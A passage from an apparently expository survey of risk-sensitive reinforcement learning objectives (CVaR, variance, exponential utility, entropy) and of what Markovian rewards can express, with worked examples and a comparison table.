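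The starting stock can also set the agent's target. Suppose each apple gives a reward of 1 and f(x) = −|x|. An agent that starts with a stock of −3 collects three apples, and the same agent collects two if it starts with −2. Using DηN, the paper's neural-network version of the method, a single agent learned to reach a range of specified scores in the video game Pong.

Discounting again adds conditions. The stock becomes (c + r)/γ after each reward r, which keeps it on the same scale as future rewards. This works only if multiplying all returns by γ does not change the agent's preferences. The function −|x| meets this condition, but exponential utility does not, because its effective risk aversion depends on time, which the stock does not record. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) avoided this problem by tracking both the discounted total and γᵗ.

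The algorithm can also fail when runs have no fixed end. Suppose an agent can wait, with a reward of 0, or stop, with a reward of 1, and its objective is the probability that the discounted return is positive. Waiting one more step is harmless if the agent stops later, so the algorithm can select "wait" in every round. The resulting policy never stops, so it never gets the reward. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the objective to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the returns can change the objective at most proportionately. It leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

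Mean minus variance is not indifferent to mixtures, even when the state includes the stock. In the two-step example with λ = 3, the score is higher for a total of 2 than for a total of 1, so the algorithm always takes the second reward and gets a score of 0.75 instead of 1. The paper proves that indifference to mixtures is necessary, because for any score that lacks it, there is an MDP in which the greedy choice can be wrong even if the stored distributions are optimal.

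Bäuerle and Ott (2011) developed an indirect way to optimise CVaR. For a fixed y, CVaR is an expected utility, and an agent that starts with a stock of −y finishes with G − y. A single run of dynamic programming with f(x) = min(x, 0) therefore solves the problem for all values of y, and a search over the starting stock finds the best y.

Without discounting, the same route works for mean minus variance if f(x) = x − λx². Adding y to the expected utility of the final stock gives

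y + E[(G − y) − λ(G − y)²] = E[G] − λE[(G − y)²]

which is the objective for a fixed y. In the two-step example with λ = 3, the search gives:

| y | Best policy for this y | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decline after a first reward of 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Always take | 0.75 |
| 2 | Always take | 0 |

The search finds the best policy at y = 1. Xia and Yu's algorithm, which improves one y at a time, could stop at y = 1.5. If the values of y lie on a grid with spacing h, the result is at most λh²/4 below the optimum, by the same argument as for per-step variance. The method needs a table with an entry for every possible stock, which can be enormous, as expected from the hardness results for return variance.

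*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses an enlarged state for the whole family of optimized certainty equivalents and replaces dynamic programming with standard learning algorithms. In a small test task, its methods learned the optimal history-dependent policy, while every policy that depends only on the current state provably fails.

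### What a reward function can express

A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that if two such rewards rank all possible runs the same way and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is an affine function of the other, G₁ = bG₂ + a with b > 0. For these values of γ, a new Markovian reward therefore cannot make an agent cautious by turning its original return G into √G, −e^(−βG) or any other non-affine increasing function of G.

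The proof relies on ties between runs. Suppose there is one state with three actions, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and γ = 0.5. Taking the middle action forever gives a return of 2, and so does taking the best action once and the worst forever after. Any reward function with the same ranking must preserve this tie, so its middle reward must also lie halfway between the other two.

The general argument uses the discounted visit count of each state-action pair, since the return is a linear function of these counts. When γ is at least 0.5, every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is a sum of distinct powers of γ, much as every number from 0 to 1 has a binary expansion. A run can therefore divide its discounted time between any two pairs in any ratio. This gives enough ties to determine the rewards up to a constant shift and a positive scale factor.

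Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but it cannot hold for every γ. If γ = 0.01 and each reward is 0, 1 or 2, then of any two runs, the one with the larger reward at the first step where their rewards differ has the higher return. Changing the reward of 2 to 1.9 therefore leaves the ranking of runs unchanged, although neither return is an affine function of the other. This matters little in practice because γ is usually 0.9 or more.

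The theorem also compares all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including those that the transition probabilities rule out. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a designer can choose rewards that transform the return in any way. Skalse and Abate give little weight to this exception because the designer would need to know the environment in detail. But in language-model training, the state is the whole text so far, so the environment is always a tree. Because the score arrives at the end, the developer can simply replace it with f(score).

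### Matching the ranking or only the optimum

Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward function expresses the task only if it reproduces the whole ranking. They require the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the better of two imperfect policies higher.

This is a demanding standard. In the earlier choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with λ = 2, always choosing 1 is best both with and without the variance penalty. With the penalty, however, choosing 1 a quarter of the time is worse than never choosing it. No reward function can reproduce this ranking, because expected reward is linear in the probability of choosing 1. If always choosing 1 is better than never choosing it, then choosing it a quarter of the time must also be better than never.

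If only the optimal policy has to match, the restriction hardly matters for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, because the designer can give a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. But the designer must already know the policy to do this, so it does not help to find the policy. No reward function can make a randomised policy, such as "play rock, paper and scissors equally often", the only optimum, because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. A reward on the original states also cannot single out a policy that depends on the running total, as a risk-averse agent's policy often must.

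Enlarging the state is more useful. Without discounting, the reward for a step can be f(new stock) − f(old stock). These differences add up to f(final stock) − f(initial stock), so maximising the expected reward maximises the expected utility. With f(x) = √x, a payment of 5 gives a reward of 1 to an agent with a stock of 4, and about 0.25 to an agent with a stock of 100. The reward is Markovian in the enlarged state, and the designer does not need to know the transition probabilities. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that this kind of reward design works only for expected utilities. Mean minus variance is not an expected utility, so it still requires the search over y.

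Skalse and Abate similarly find that, for agents with several reward functions, a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on the expected returns only if it is a weighted sum of the original rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 of the first reward, another earns 1 of the second, and the agent wants to maximise the smaller of the two expected returns. It should choose each action half the time, but under any weighted sum, always taking one of the actions would do at least as well. Each expected return is linear in the visit frequencies, and the smaller of the two is concave, so this is also a convex MDP that no fixed reward can replace.

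### A risk measure on the visits of one run

The risk-aware general-utility MDP of Santos and colleagues combines both departures from expected return. It scores each run by a function F of that run's visit frequencies d₁, then applies a risk measure to the distribution of scores. Their main choice is exponential utility, so that in the convention used here the agent maximises

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βF(d₁))]

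If F is linear, this is the exponential utility of the return. As β approaches zero, it becomes the average utility of a single run, E[F(d₁)]. The usual state-entropy objective, F(E[d₁]), is not a special case because it averages the frequencies before applying F.

A four-step version of the three-room robot example shows how the two parts interact. The robot starts in the middle room and can always move safely between the middle and left rooms. The passage to the right room wrecks it with probability 0.2, and a wrecked robot stays in a fourth state, "wrecked", for the rest of the run.

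| Plan | Outcome | Entropy of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between middle and left | Certain | 0.69 |
| Try the passage at once, then go left | Success (80%) | 1.04 |
| Try the passage at once, then go left | Wrecked (20%) | 0.56 |

Trying the passage at once has a mean score of 0.94. Its certainty equivalent is 0.92 at β = 1, 0.72 at β = 10 and 0.64 at β = 20, while shuttling has a certainty equivalent of 0.69 at every β. The robot switches from the risky plan to the safe one when β reaches about 12.

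In a third plan, the robot goes left first, returns to the middle and tries the passage on the last step. It scores 1.04 whether or not it is wrecked, because "wrecked" counts as one more state to visit. Even an extremely risk-averse robot would choose this plan. This is a weakness in the objective, and a designer who cares about the robot would have to penalise the wreck separately.

To find good policies, Santos and colleagues include the record of visits in the state and give the score F(d₁) at the end of the run. Exponential utility satisfies both of Marthe and colleagues' conditions, so dynamic programming would work on this enlarged problem, but the number of states becomes too large. With discounting, a visit at step t adds γᵗ to the record, so the record generally preserves the order of the visits and takes as much memory as the full history. The agent therefore plans during the run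 with a risk-sensitive version of Monte Carlo tree search.

The method closely matched an exact solution on an ordinary reward task. Santos and colleagues then tested how well it explored a 10 × 10 grid where difficult terrain could trap the agent, using a score that was lower when visits were more even. Raising β from 0.001 to 1,000 increased the average score from 0.167 to 0.30 but reduced the worst score in 128 runs from 0.93 to 0.48. In an imitation task on the same grid, the most cautious agent mostly avoided difficult terrain for the first 40 steps and entered it later, when getting trapped would affect less of the discounted run.

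The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Planning only H steps ahead adds an error of up to 8Lγᴴ, where L measures how quickly F changes with the frequencies. For the imitation task, with L = 4, γ = 0.99 and H = 99, this bound is 11.8, although the objective is a squared distance that cannot exceed 2.

### The cases side by side

The table below gives the curvature of the objective as a function of the quantity in the second column. The variance rows cover penalties on variance rather than limits, because a limit can require randomisation. If the run has a fixed length, the best policy in any row may also depend on the time.

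| Objective | Non-linear in | Curvature | Policy needed | Solution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Neither returns nor frequencies | Linear | Deterministic, current state | Bellman equation or linear program |
| Return variance | Distribution of returns | Convex | Deterministic, with running total | Dynamic programming with a search over y |
| CVaR | Distribution of returns | Convex | Deterministic, with running total | Dynamic programming with a search over y |
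| Exponential utility, β > 0 | Return of a run | Concave | Deterministic, current state, plus time if discounted | Multiplicative Bellman equation |
| Per-step variance | Average visit frequencies | Convex | Deterministic, current state | Ordinary MDPs with a search over y |
| Action entropy | Average visit frequencies | Concave | Random, current state | Soft Bellman equation |
| State entropy | Average visit frequencies | Concave | Often random, current state | Repeated pseudo-rewards and a mixture of policies |
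| Entropy of a single run, with or without risk aversion | Visit frequencies of that run | Concave | Deterministic, with record of visits | Dynamic programming over histories, or tree search |
| Risk-seeking language-model training, β < 0 | Score of an answer | Convex | Deterministic, with the text so far as the state | Policy gradient with exponential weights |
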